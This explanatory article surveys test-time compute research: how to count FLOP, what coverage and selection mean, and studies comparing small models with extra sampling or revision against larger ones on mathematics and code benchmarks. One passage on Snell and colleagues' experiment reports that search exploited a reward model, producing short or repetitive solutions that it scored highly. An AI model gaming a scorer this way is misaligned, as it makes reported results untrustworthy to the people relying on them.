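# Test-time compute as a way for small models to match much larger ones

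## How a model spends compute when it answers

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation that a language model uses to answer a question after training, with its weights unchanged. For years developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them longer. A finished model can also do more work on each question. It can write many answers and have a checking program pick one, or it can reason for tens of thousands of words before answering. In several experiments this extra work has brought models of 1 to 10 billion parameters level with models ten to several hundred times larger on mathematics, programming and formal proof. How far the effect goes matters to anyone who cannot afford a large training run, and to lawmakers whose rules count training compute. The answer depends partly on what people mean when they write that a small model "matches"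 a large one.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

The adjustable numbers inside a language model are its parameters, or weights. Model names often give the count, with B for billion. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the 8B model has 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, and the 405B model has 126 layers, each 16,384 wide (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A collection of web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

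Training sets the model's parameters. The model computes a probability for every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed. The model computes next-token probabilities for the user's text, a program picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats. The compute used for an answer therefore grows with each token generated.

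Compute for both training and answering is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much compute. Together the two passes take about 6N FLOP per token, or about 6ND for a training run over D tokens. Both estimates go back to Kaplan and colleagues. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses the same method, and researchers still do in 2026.

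A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, takes N to be the parameters active per token. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, stores 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it needs few FLOP per token but a lot of memory. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training algorithm rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N FLOP per token for the forward pass that writes each answer, 2N for a reference copy of the model to reread it, and the usual 6N for training, or about 10N in all. All of this is training compute, including the part spent writing answers.

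Now take a 3B model that writes 100,000 tokens, some 70,000 words, and a 300B model that writes 1,000:

- 3B model: 2 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP
- 300B model: 2 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10³ = 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

By this rule the two answers use the same compute, even though the small model writes a hundred times as much. The small model also takes less compute to train. According to *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, developers train modern models on the order of 10 trillion tokens. Training on that much text takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP for the 3B model and 1.8 × 10²⁵ for the 300B model. The difference is enough compute for about 30 billion answers of the size above. But training happens once and inference happens with every question, so a small model that needs more FLOP per answer than the large one can still use more compute in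 total if enough people use it.

The 2N rule omits the work of attending to earlier tokens, which is significant in this example. For each new token, the model uses a stored record of all the earlier ones (the KV cache), so this work grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because it is minor when the model's width is well above one-twelfth of the text's length. Here, one-twelfth of 100,000 tokens is about 8,300, while a 3B model might have 36 layers of width 2,600. For that shape, the fuller formula in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) adds about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The long answer then takes roughly four times the compute that the simple rule gives, while the figure for the 300B model's short answer barely changes. If the 3B model instead generates a hundred separate answers of 1,000 tokens, the addition is only about 3%. *Distillation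 Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that, for models of fixed proportions, the correction relative to 2N rises with the length of the text and falls with the cube root of N. It is therefore largest for small models that generate long texts, although some newer designs reduce it by limiting how far back most layers attend.

### Three ways of spending more

The simplest method is to have the model answer the same question many times, each time from scratch. Randomness in the choice of tokens makes the answers differ. Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Since no attempt depends on another, they can run in parallel, and with enough chips the user waits little longer than for a single attempt.

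A model can instead spend the extra tokens on one continuous attempt. It can repeatedly criticise and rewrite its answer, or reason for longer before it answers. This intermediate text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In a toy example from Xiao and Zhu, a model works out 15% of 80 by adding 10%, which is 8, and half of that, which is 4. Traces on hard problems can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and each token takes as much compute as a token of the answer. Unlike parallel attempts, later text can build on earlier text, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to revise its solutions to mathematics problems, and it turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones. They therefore chose among all the answers in the chain instead of always taking the last.

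In search, a program scores partial solutions, drops the weak ones and has the model continue the rest. In beam search, for example, the model might write 16 different first steps. A process reward model, a second model that scores individual steps, ranks them. The program keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again. This repeats until the solutions are complete. Search uses fewer tokens on bad starts than independent attempts do, but because it relies on the scorer at every step, a bad scorer can cause a good solution to be dropped early.

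### Coverage

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Another name for it, common in research on programming, is pass@k. For a single problem it follows from the chance p that one attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so at least one succeeds with probability

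1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model is right one time in ten (p = 0.1) and makes eight attempts (k = 8), the chance that all eight fail is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, so coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is 57%. Reaching 90% coverage takes 22 attempts at p = 0.1, 230 at p = 0.01 and about 2,300 at p = 0.001. At p = 0, no number of attempts is enough. Brown and colleagues seem to have met that case with the Pythia models, an older open family of up to 12 billion parameters, which solved none of a set of programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

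Using a model's average benchmark score as p in the formula overstates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds one time in five on half of the problems and never on the other half. Its average score is 0.1, so the formula predicts 57% coverage after eight attempts, but the true figure is 42%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that all k attempts failed fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. Across the whole set, improvement was much slower. The negative logarithm of average coverage followed a power law, a·k^(−b), so each doubling of the attempts shrank it by the same factor. They traced the slowdown to problems with a tiny p. A few attempts are enough to solve the easy problems, and the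 remaining gains come from problems the model very rarely solves.

Because p is unknown in practice, researchers estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. For each problem, they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include no correct answer. They subtract that probability from one and average the results over all problems to get the published pass@k.

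### Selection

Coverage is useful to a user only if a person or program can pick the correct answer from the candidates without an answer key. Every answer in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that prints all thousand numbers has 100% coverage without doing any mathematics. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) express the rate of correct final answers as coverage times the chance of choosing a correct candidate when there is one.

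The second factor can be small. Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts the 8B Llama 3 made at each problem from MATH, a collection of competition questions, from 100 to 10,000. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but among their methods for choosing an answer, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%. To check whether the model was reaching correct answers by lucky guessing, as with the thousand-number program, they read 105 chains of thought that had ended in correct answers to easier school problems, and found over 90% of them sound. So at least with that model, there was usually real reasoning for a better selection method to find. Lucky guessing is a greater concern with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model they tested, whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%.

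Majority vote needs no judge, because a program draws several answers and keeps the most common final one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hunch that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistakes differ. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's 540B model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A 20B model rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, so voting did not let the weak model catch up. The vote can succeed even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are spread thinly. But if one mistake is more common than the right answer, more samples make that mistake more likely to win, so the guide overstates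 the method when it lists steady improvement with more samples as a property. Voting also requires answers that can match, so it suits numbers and does little for proofs or programs.

Best-of-N draws N complete answers and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is anything that judges a candidate, and a great deal depends on which sort is available:

- A test suite runs a program on sample inputs. It is cheap, but it can pass a wrong program that the tests happen not to catch, or fail a right one. In CodeContests, a set of programming problems, Brown and colleagues found that known correct solutions failed the tests for 35 of 122 problems.
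- A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. What it cannot tell is whether the formal statement captures the question someone meant to ask.
- A trained scoring model estimates how likely a solution is to be right, from the finished answer or step by step. Xiao and Zhu show why the difference matters with a solution of 2x + 4 = 10 that reaches x = 3 through nonsense: a scorer that looks only at the result would approve it.
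- A language model acting as judge reads the candidates and picks one or comments on them. It works on almost any task, costs tokens of its own, and may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

With an imperfect verifier, a larger N also gives wrong answers more chances to earn a high score. Epoch AI reproduces estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of how far repeated sampling can replace training. When answers are easy to verify, it could reduce training compute by up to a factor of 1,000, using up to a million times as much inference compute. When they are hard to verify, the reduction falls to a factor of 10, with about 28 times as much inference compute. The estimates are old and rough, but the gap between the two cases is large. In March 2026, *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) still described selection as a main bottleneck. It improves on ordinary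 scorers by having the verifier read all the candidates together.

### The benchmarks, and what "match" can mean

Four tests recur in the experiments:

- MATH-500 is a set of 500 test questions from MATH, at the level of high-school competitions.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 15 problems to a paper and two papers a year.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems and keeps adding new ones, so that models are less likely to have met them in training; hidden tests grade the programs.
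- MiniF2F states mathematics problems in formal languages such as Lean, and an answer is a complete proof that the checker accepts.

A small model may "match" a large one only in the sense that both reach the same score on one such benchmark. This is the weakest sense of matching and the easiest to reach by chance, because with 30 AIME problems in a year, a single problem moves the score by more than three points. It also doesn't account for how much compute each model used.

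Matching a larger model's score at equal FLOP is a stronger claim, but it depends on whether the FLOP count includes training. Brown and colleagues counted only inference when they compared the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. The 8B model had higher coverage at every budget on MATH, GSM8K and MiniF2F, while the 70B model almost always did better on CodeContests. Snell and colleagues also counted training, so their comparison depends on how many questions the model will answer over its lifetime.

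Buyers care about comparisons at equal cost, which can differ from comparisons at equal FLOP because prices also depend on how fully the work uses the chips and on the seller's margin. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, Brown and colleagues paid $10.80 in total for five attempts per fault by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which solved 29.6%. One attempt per fault cost $39 with GPT-4o, which solved 24.0%, and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%. However, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct is not a small model, and the benchmark's own tests picked out the successful attempts, so a buyer without such tests would have solved fewer faults.

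None of the results above establishes that a small model can match a large one in general ability. That is a much larger claim, because the small model would have to replace the large one across many kinds of work, including answering factual questions. Composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* uses to rank open models, come closer to testing general ability than a mathematics contest does.

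The comparison also depends on how the large model was allowed to answer. Snell and colleagues had their larger model answer once, choosing the most likely token at each step, while the small one could sample, revise and search. A small model that wins under these conditions has beaten the large model's quick answer, and the large model could have sampled too. Yang and colleagues also let their strong reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, answer only once, but its answer to a mathematics problem could run to 131,072 tokens, including the reasoning. A weaker model has a much larger gap to close with extra attempts when the stronger model already reasons at such length.

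## The 2024 test against a model 14 times larger

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model, or train a smaller one and use the remaining compute when it answers questions. In August 2024, Snell and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind compared these options on competition mathematics, keeping the total compute for training and answering equal. The smaller model could beat one about 14 times larger on problems where it already had some success, but not on the hardest problems. The larger model also did better by comparison when the models had to answer more questions.

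### The two methods and the difficulty bins

The small model was PaLM 2-S*, a version of Google's PaLM 2. Snell and colleagues give the ratio of the two models' sizes but not the sizes themselves, so "small" here only means smaller than the other model. They chose mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and has to reason from it. They used 12,000 MATH questions for training and the 500 questions in MATH-500 for testing.

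To measure difficulty, the researchers sampled 2,048 answers to each test question from PaLM 2-S* and computed the share that were correct. They sorted the questions by this share into five bins of about a hundred each, from easiest (bin 1) to hardest (bin 5). These bins predicted the value of extra inference better than the difficulty levels that come with MATH, presumably because they reflect how often this particular model fails. For each bin and each budget, the researchers found the method that worked best on half the questions and measured its accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves.

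One method was search guided by a process reward model. A reward model trained on human labels of GPT-4's solutions was easy to exploit, even with plain best-of-N. The researchers therefore had PaLM 2-S* finish each partial solution 16 times and trained a reward model to predict how often it would reach the right answer. Beam search did better than best-of-N with small budgets but often did worse with large ones. On questions in bins 1 and 2, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, and some of its solutions were only a step or two long or contained repetitive steps that the reward model scored highly. In bins 3 and 4, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N.

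The other method was revision. Asking an ordinary model to correct itself does little for its mathematics, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* to revise its answers. From 64 sampled answers per training question, they built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They chose a final wrong answer whose text resembled the correct one, so that the model would learn to repair a mistake instead of starting again. The revision model's accuracy kept rising beyond the four attempts it had seen in training. Accuracy on easy questions was highest when the whole budget went to one chain of revisions, and on harder questions when it was split among several parallel chains. By choosing the mix for each difficulty bin, the researchers beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the samples, for example 64 instead of 256. However, when they trained the model further with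 a simple form of reinforcement learning, extra revisions made its answers substantially worse.

### How much extra inference the small model may use

Let N be the small model's parameters, D its pretraining tokens, and T the tokens it would generate over its lifetime if it answered each question once. Pretraining takes 6ND FLOP and inference 2NT. A model M times larger, trained on the same amount of text, takes M times as much of both. If the small model's inference grows by a factor F, the two totals are equal when

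6ND + F × 2NT = M × (6ND + 2NT).

Subtracting 6ND from both sides and dividing by 2NT gives

F = M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R = T/D, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens. The M is there because every token from the large model takes M times the compute. The rest is the training compute that the small model saved, shared out over all the tokens it will ever generate. With M = 14 the formula becomes F = 14 + 39/R, and the three values of R that Snell and colleagues used give:

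| R | Factor for the small model's inference | Small model's inference compute relative to the large model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 times |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 times |

If pretraining took a trillion tokens and each answer takes a thousand, R = 0.16 means 160 million answers over the model's lifetime, and R = 22 means 22 billion. Training the smaller model saves the same amount of compute in both cases, but at R = 22 that saving is spread over about 140 times as many answers, which leaves the small model with hardly more compute per answer than the large one. As R grows, F falls towards 14 but never below it.

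Large commercial services fall towards the heavy end. Epoch AI cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. At the time, training a modern model took around 10 trillion tokens. If a single model had generated all of OpenAI's output, R would have reached 3.6 within a year, and F would have been about 25.

The formula is for someone who both trains and runs the model. Someone who downloads two finished open models trained neither, so the training term disappears and F is 14. That is close to the heavy-use case, the worst of the three for the small model. The factor of 258 applies only to a developer who is deciding what to train and expects to use it lightly.

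The 2024 formula also omits the compute for scoring answers. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, counts 4N FLOP per inference token instead of 2N, because a verifier has to read what the model writes. The formula becomes M + 1.5(M − 1)/R. The factors of 258, 63 and 16 now correspond to R of 0.08, 0.40 and 11, so the small model can serve only half as many questions on the same terms. This is still a little generous to the small model, because it also counts 4N per token for the large model, which answers once and needs no verifier. Counting 2N for the large model would lower the factor for heavy use from 16 to about 9.

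### Results by difficulty

The large model answered each question once, using greedy decoding (no sampling). On questions in bins 1 to 3, and sometimes bin 4, the small model with extra inference usually did better if R was low. On harder questions, or when R was high, the larger model was often the better use of compute.

The results varied widely with question difficulty and how heavily the model was used. For easy questions and light use, Snell and colleagues report that the small model's accuracy was 21.6% higher than the large model's with revision and 19.1% higher with search. These are relative differences, so a 20% lead would be 72 correct answers against 60. For medium questions and a middling R, the small model was 3.5% ahead with revision but 35.6% behind with search. For hard questions and heavy use, it was 37.2% behind with revision. With search it was 52.9% behind, so it had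 less than half the large model's accuracy.

In bin 5, no search method made meaningful progress at any budget. This partly follows from how the researchers made the bins. A question is in bin 5 because almost none of the model's 2,048 sampled answers were correct, so a few hundred more samples from the same model are unlikely to do much better. Pretraining a larger model can raise the chance that each attempt succeeds. Search mostly makes better use of the existing chance, and revision raises that chance only when the model's first attempts are close to correct.

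Revision may have done better partly because of training. The revision model was fine-tuned on thousands of MATH questions, while the large model was a base model without that fine-tuning. In the search experiments, PaLM 2-S* generated solutions without such fine-tuning, although its scorer was trained on MATH. Those experiments are therefore a cleaner test of extra inference alone, and the small model did worse in them than it did with revision.

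### What the comparison leaves out

The largest omission is the compute used to sort the questions. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per question to find out which method suited it, eight times the roughly 256 that the small model had for answering it in the light-use case. If those samples counted toward the small model's compute on every question, the two totals would be equal only at an R of about 0.02 or less. They acknowledge this extra compute and note that a system could reuse the samples in the search itself, or that a model could learn to predict difficulty from the question.

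The equal-compute results also use difficulty bins made with the answer key. A deployed system has no answer key, so the researchers made a second set of bins from the verifier's average score on the same 2,048 samples. The second set gave similar curves, although choosing the method by difficulty helped less for search at high budgets. The need for an answer key is therefore a smaller problem than the number of samples.

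The large model gave only one answer, which put it at the greatest disadvantage at R = 0.16, where the small model used 18 times as much inference compute as the large one. Snell and colleagues also put all of the extra pretraining compute into parameters, so the large model trained on no more text than the small one. They left it to others to test a model that grows in both parameters and data, which might have performed better.

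The experiment covers one small model and one subject, mathematics. Two other groups, mentioned in the 2025 version, reproduced the main finding with open Llama and Qwen models, but they also worked on mathematics. Snell and colleagues write that it is unclear how far the result extends beyond mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to check.

### Estimates of the exchange rate

Before this experiment, Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed ways of trading training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI quotes their 2023 rule of thumb that each technique can cut one by about a factor of 10 while raising the other by somewhat more. Pruning, which removes parameters from a model, could change each by about a factor of 10, and the tree search that game-playing programs use could change each by about a factor of 40. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on the same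 work to estimate that ten times as much inference is often worth three to ten times as much pretraining.

The 2024 results fit this rule fairly well. Replacing a model 14 times larger cuts training compute by a factor of 14, so the small model should need somewhat more than 14 times the large model's inference compute to match it. It gets that much only under light use, where it has 18 times as much. Revision did better than the rule predicts on medium questions, winning narrowly with 4.5 times the inference compute.

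Epoch AI also used the rule to work out how a developer should divide its compute. If training takes 1 unit and inference takes 100, the developer can move to 10 units of each and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. A developer that uses most of its compute for inference should therefore use more of it for training. Heavy use favoured the larger model in the test by Snell and colleagues for the same reason.

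*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared inference compute alone, but gave both sizes of model the same methods. The main pair was Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B, two open models specialised for mathematics. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the 7B model needed about half the inference FLOP of the 34B model to reach similar accuracy.

That factor of two depends on which compute is counted. In one comparison, 256 solutions from the 7B model took 10.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and gave 45.5% accuracy, while 64 solutions from the 34B model took 12.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and gave 46.7%. The 34B model used 4.8 times as much compute per solution, which matches the ratio of the models' sizes, so the count covers only generating the solutions. But a 34B reward model scored the solutions in both cases, and reading a token with it takes almost five times the compute of generating one with the 7B model. Including the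 scorer brings the totals to about 5.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the 7B model and 2.4 × 10¹⁵ for the 34B model, which eliminates the smaller model's advantage.

The small model did better with REBASE, Wu and colleagues' search method, which writes more continuations of the partial solutions that score well. With 32 solutions it reached 46.8%, matching the 34B model's score with 64 independent samples, and used roughly a third of the compute, including the scorer. A better search method can therefore make up for a smaller model, but the 34B model pulled ahead, at 49.2%, when it used REBASE too.

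Wu and colleagues also tested how the best size of model changes with the budget for each question, using Pythia models on GSM8K. Small models were best at low budgets. At higher ones their accuracy levelled off, because with enough samples a vote settles on whichever answer the model and scorer favour, right or wrong. For a budget of C FLOP and a model with N parameters, they fitted

log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03.

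By this equation, someone with ten times the inference budget should use a model about 6.9 times larger and generate about 1.4 times as many tokens. The equation was fitted to older models solving school word problems, so the exact numbers may not apply to newer models or other tasks. Still, most of the extra budget goes to a larger model, which suggests that more samples alone may not make up for a smaller one.

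*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on benchmark results from many released models. On GPQA-diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the best 10²⁵ FLOP models reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Either figure is close to the 2023 rule. However, the comparison mixes models of different designs and dates, and it counts tokens instead of FLOP.

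Ruiloba Portilla also compared a closer pair, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which came out on the same day. Training the larger model took nine times as much compute, although it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token against the smaller model's 3.6 billion. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised its score about five times as much as it raised the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per token. This agrees with the 2024 finding that extra inference is a better substitute for training on easier tasks, and in this comparison both models could reason at length.

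### Training a model that will answer many times

All of these comparisons use models that had already been trained. A developer who knows in advance that a model will make many attempts at each question might train it differently.

*FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) suggests stopping training early. The researchers tested an unfinished version of TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, that had used 92% less training compute than the final one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the unfinished model solved slightly more problems with eight attempts at each than the finished model did with one. But the score for eight attempts is coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, and the finished model did better when it also had eight attempts.

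They also calculate how much inference would use up the compute saved in training. Suppose a model stops at 40% of its planned training and then needs eight times the inference compute. By their formula, it uses less total compute than the fully trained model until it has served about half as many tokens as the full training run would have used. The formula assumes that a training token takes six times the compute of an inference token. With the usual estimates of 6N per training token and 2N per inference token, the ratio is three, and the limit falls to about a quarter.

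In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (April 2026), Roberts, Cho and colleagues keep training compute fixed and vary model size. The usual guide to size is the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind derived in 2022. It recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter and ignores the compute used for inference. Developers already go far beyond that ratio to make their models cheap to run. Meta, for example, trained the 8B Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Roberts and colleagues asked what the ratio should be if the model will also sample many answers.

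They set one budget for training, 6ND, and a separate one for inference, C = 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts. A model half the size therefore gets twice as many attempts. They then added a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula for a model's error:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ, with k = C/(2N).

E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to real models. A smaller N increases A/N^α but leaves compute for more training tokens and attempts, which shrink the other two terms. A second version predicts coverage directly and allows for some questions being much harder than others.

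Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They had trained 21 of these themselves, well past the Chinchilla ratio. Under both versions, the best models were much smaller and trained on much more text. When the formulas were fitted only to the other 85 models, their predictions for the 21 new ones were off by 2.8% for the error formula and 8.4% for the coverage formula, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

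The new models also did better in direct comparisons on all eight tasks, with a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model reached 49.9% coverage, compared with 27.3% for the best Chinchilla-style model, which had 455 million parameters. Going by the budgets, the smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and had 27 attempts, while the larger one trained on about 9 billion tokens and had two. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although sometimes narrower. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8% and a 347-million-parameter model scored 57.6%.

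These scores also measure coverage, with no selection step. Roberts and colleagues used each model's probability for the correct answer to calculate how often k attempts would include it, without generating any answers. On some tasks both scores were tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions. The small models also used as much training compute as the larger ones, so the method helps a developer use a training budget well but does not reduce it. Roberts and colleagues made forecasts for budgets up to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest at which they tested a model.

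## Repeated attempts at code checked by tests: a 7B model against a 32B model

Programming suits repeated attempts, because a computer can run each program and discard those that fail a test. In 2024 Brown and colleagues found that on CodeContests, the coverage of Google's Gemma-2B (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-attempt system fixed 43%. Within a family of models, a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach any given coverage. On mathematics problems, which came without tests, choosing answers by voting or with a reward model turned little of the added coverage into correct final answers, and both methods stopped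 improving at around 100 attempts.

Thousands of attempts per problem are too many for most uses. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) asked how few attempts a small model needs to equal one attempt from a larger model, and whether the small model still saves memory, time and energy. They mainly compare the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models that Alibaba released in 2024.

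### Eight attempts against one

The procedure for each task is as follows:

1. The model reads the task and writes eight programs in parallel.
2. A computer runs all eight on a set of visible tests.
3. Among the programs that pass, the system returns the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, a rough measure of the model's confidence. If none passes, the system chooses among all eight in the same way.
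4. Hidden tests, which the system could not use in choosing, decide whether the returned program is correct.

Two of the four benchmarks, HumanEval+ (164 short Python functions) and MBPP+ (378 simple Python tasks), are stricter versions of older ones. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which adds many automatically generated inputs to the original tests and catches wrong programs that those tests missed. Here the original tests are the visible ones. For 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems, the visible tests are the examples published with each problem. BigCodeBench tasks have longer instructions and use many software libraries. The researchers split the tests for its 1,034 usable tasks into a visible and a hidden part.

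| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | 32B, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 81.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 89.4% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | 27.5% | 27.1% | 35.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9% | 62.7% | 56.6% | 67.1% |

With eight attempts, the 7B model matched the 32B model's single attempt on MBPP+ and on LiveCodeBench, where its lead of 0.4 points is less than one problem. It was clearly ahead on the other two benchmarks. When the 32B model also had eight attempts, it led on every benchmark except HumanEval+. The 32B model is only 4.3 times the size of the 7B model, compared with 14 times in the experiment by Snell and colleagues.

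Eight attempts by the 7B model took less memory, time and energy than one attempt by the 32B model. The 7B model's weights take up 15.2 GB and the 32B model's 65.5 GB. Eight attempts at an MBPP+ task add only about 0.1 GB of KV cache, because the programs are short and the attempts share one prompt. Including the overhead of the serving software, peak memory was 21.6 GB for the 7B model and 73.0 GB for the 32B model. On Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, the 7B model's eight attempts were 1.3 times faster than the 32B model's one on BigCodeBench, about twice as fast on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and 5.9 times faster on LiveCodeBench. The 32B model used from 1.3 times as much energy on BigCodeBench to 6.7 times as much on LiveCodeBench.

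Answer length probably explains much of the LiveCodeBench figure. Judging by the KV cache each attempt added, the 32B model wrote almost three times as much per answer on LiveCodeBench as on MBPP+, while the 7B model wrote about the same amount on both.

### Why eight attempts can take less time than one

If the programs are equally long, eight from the 7B model take almost twice as many FLOP as one from the 32B model. They can still finish sooner because arithmetic is usually not what limits the speed. To produce a token, a chip has to move all the model's weights from memory to its processors, and for a single text this takes much longer than the calculations. If the chip extends eight texts at once, it moves the weights once for all eight. Galanti and colleagues estimate the time for one step, with B texts and a model of P parameters, as the larger of two times:

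- moving the weights: bytes per parameter × P / memory bandwidth
- calculating: 2BP / FLOP per second

The first does not depend on B. With 16-bit weights, the two times are equal at about 150 texts on Nvidia's older A100 chip and about 290 on the B200. Below these numbers, another text adds little time.

The saving is greatest for someone who runs the model on their own machine, because most of a personal computer's processing power sits idle while the model writes for a single user. A data centre fills this spare capacity with other customers' requests, so extra attempts there use capacity that it could otherwise sell.

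The same estimate gives the number of attempts at which the small model loses its speed advantage. This number is the ratio of the models' sizes times the chip's break-even number of texts, divided by the number of prompts the chip is already handling. For these two models on a B200, it is about 1,250 with a single user and about 21 with 60 prompts at once, as in the MBPP+ workload. In the measurements for that workload, the 7B model was still slightly faster with 16 attempts than the 32B model with one, but much slower with 32. This is close to the estimate, though partly by luck, since the estimate ignores attention, the KV cache and differences in length.

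The B200 has an unusually large amount of processing power for its memory bandwidth, so Galanti and colleagues also tested two Apple computers with 64 GB of memory, an M3 Max and an M5 Pro. The 32B model's weights would have nearly filled that memory, so they used the 14B model as the large one. The 7B model matched the 14B model's single-attempt accuracy with two attempts on three benchmarks and four on LiveCodeBench, and was 1.5 to 2.4 times faster. Pairing the 3B model with the 14B model is closer to the main comparison, because the 14B model is 4.3 times as large. The 3B model needed four attempts on HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, where it was more than twice as fast. On LiveCodeBench it needed 16, and it took longer and used more energy than the 14B model on both computers.

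### A correct program has to be within reach

Retrying is therefore worthwhile, according to Galanti and colleagues, only if the small model can produce a correct program within a modest number of attempts, before the spare capacity runs out. On MBPP+, the first four attempts gave the 7B model 83% of the gain it got from 50, and took 1.35 times as long as a single attempt. Eight attempts gave 93% of the gain in 1.73 times the time, and all 50 took nearly nine times as long.

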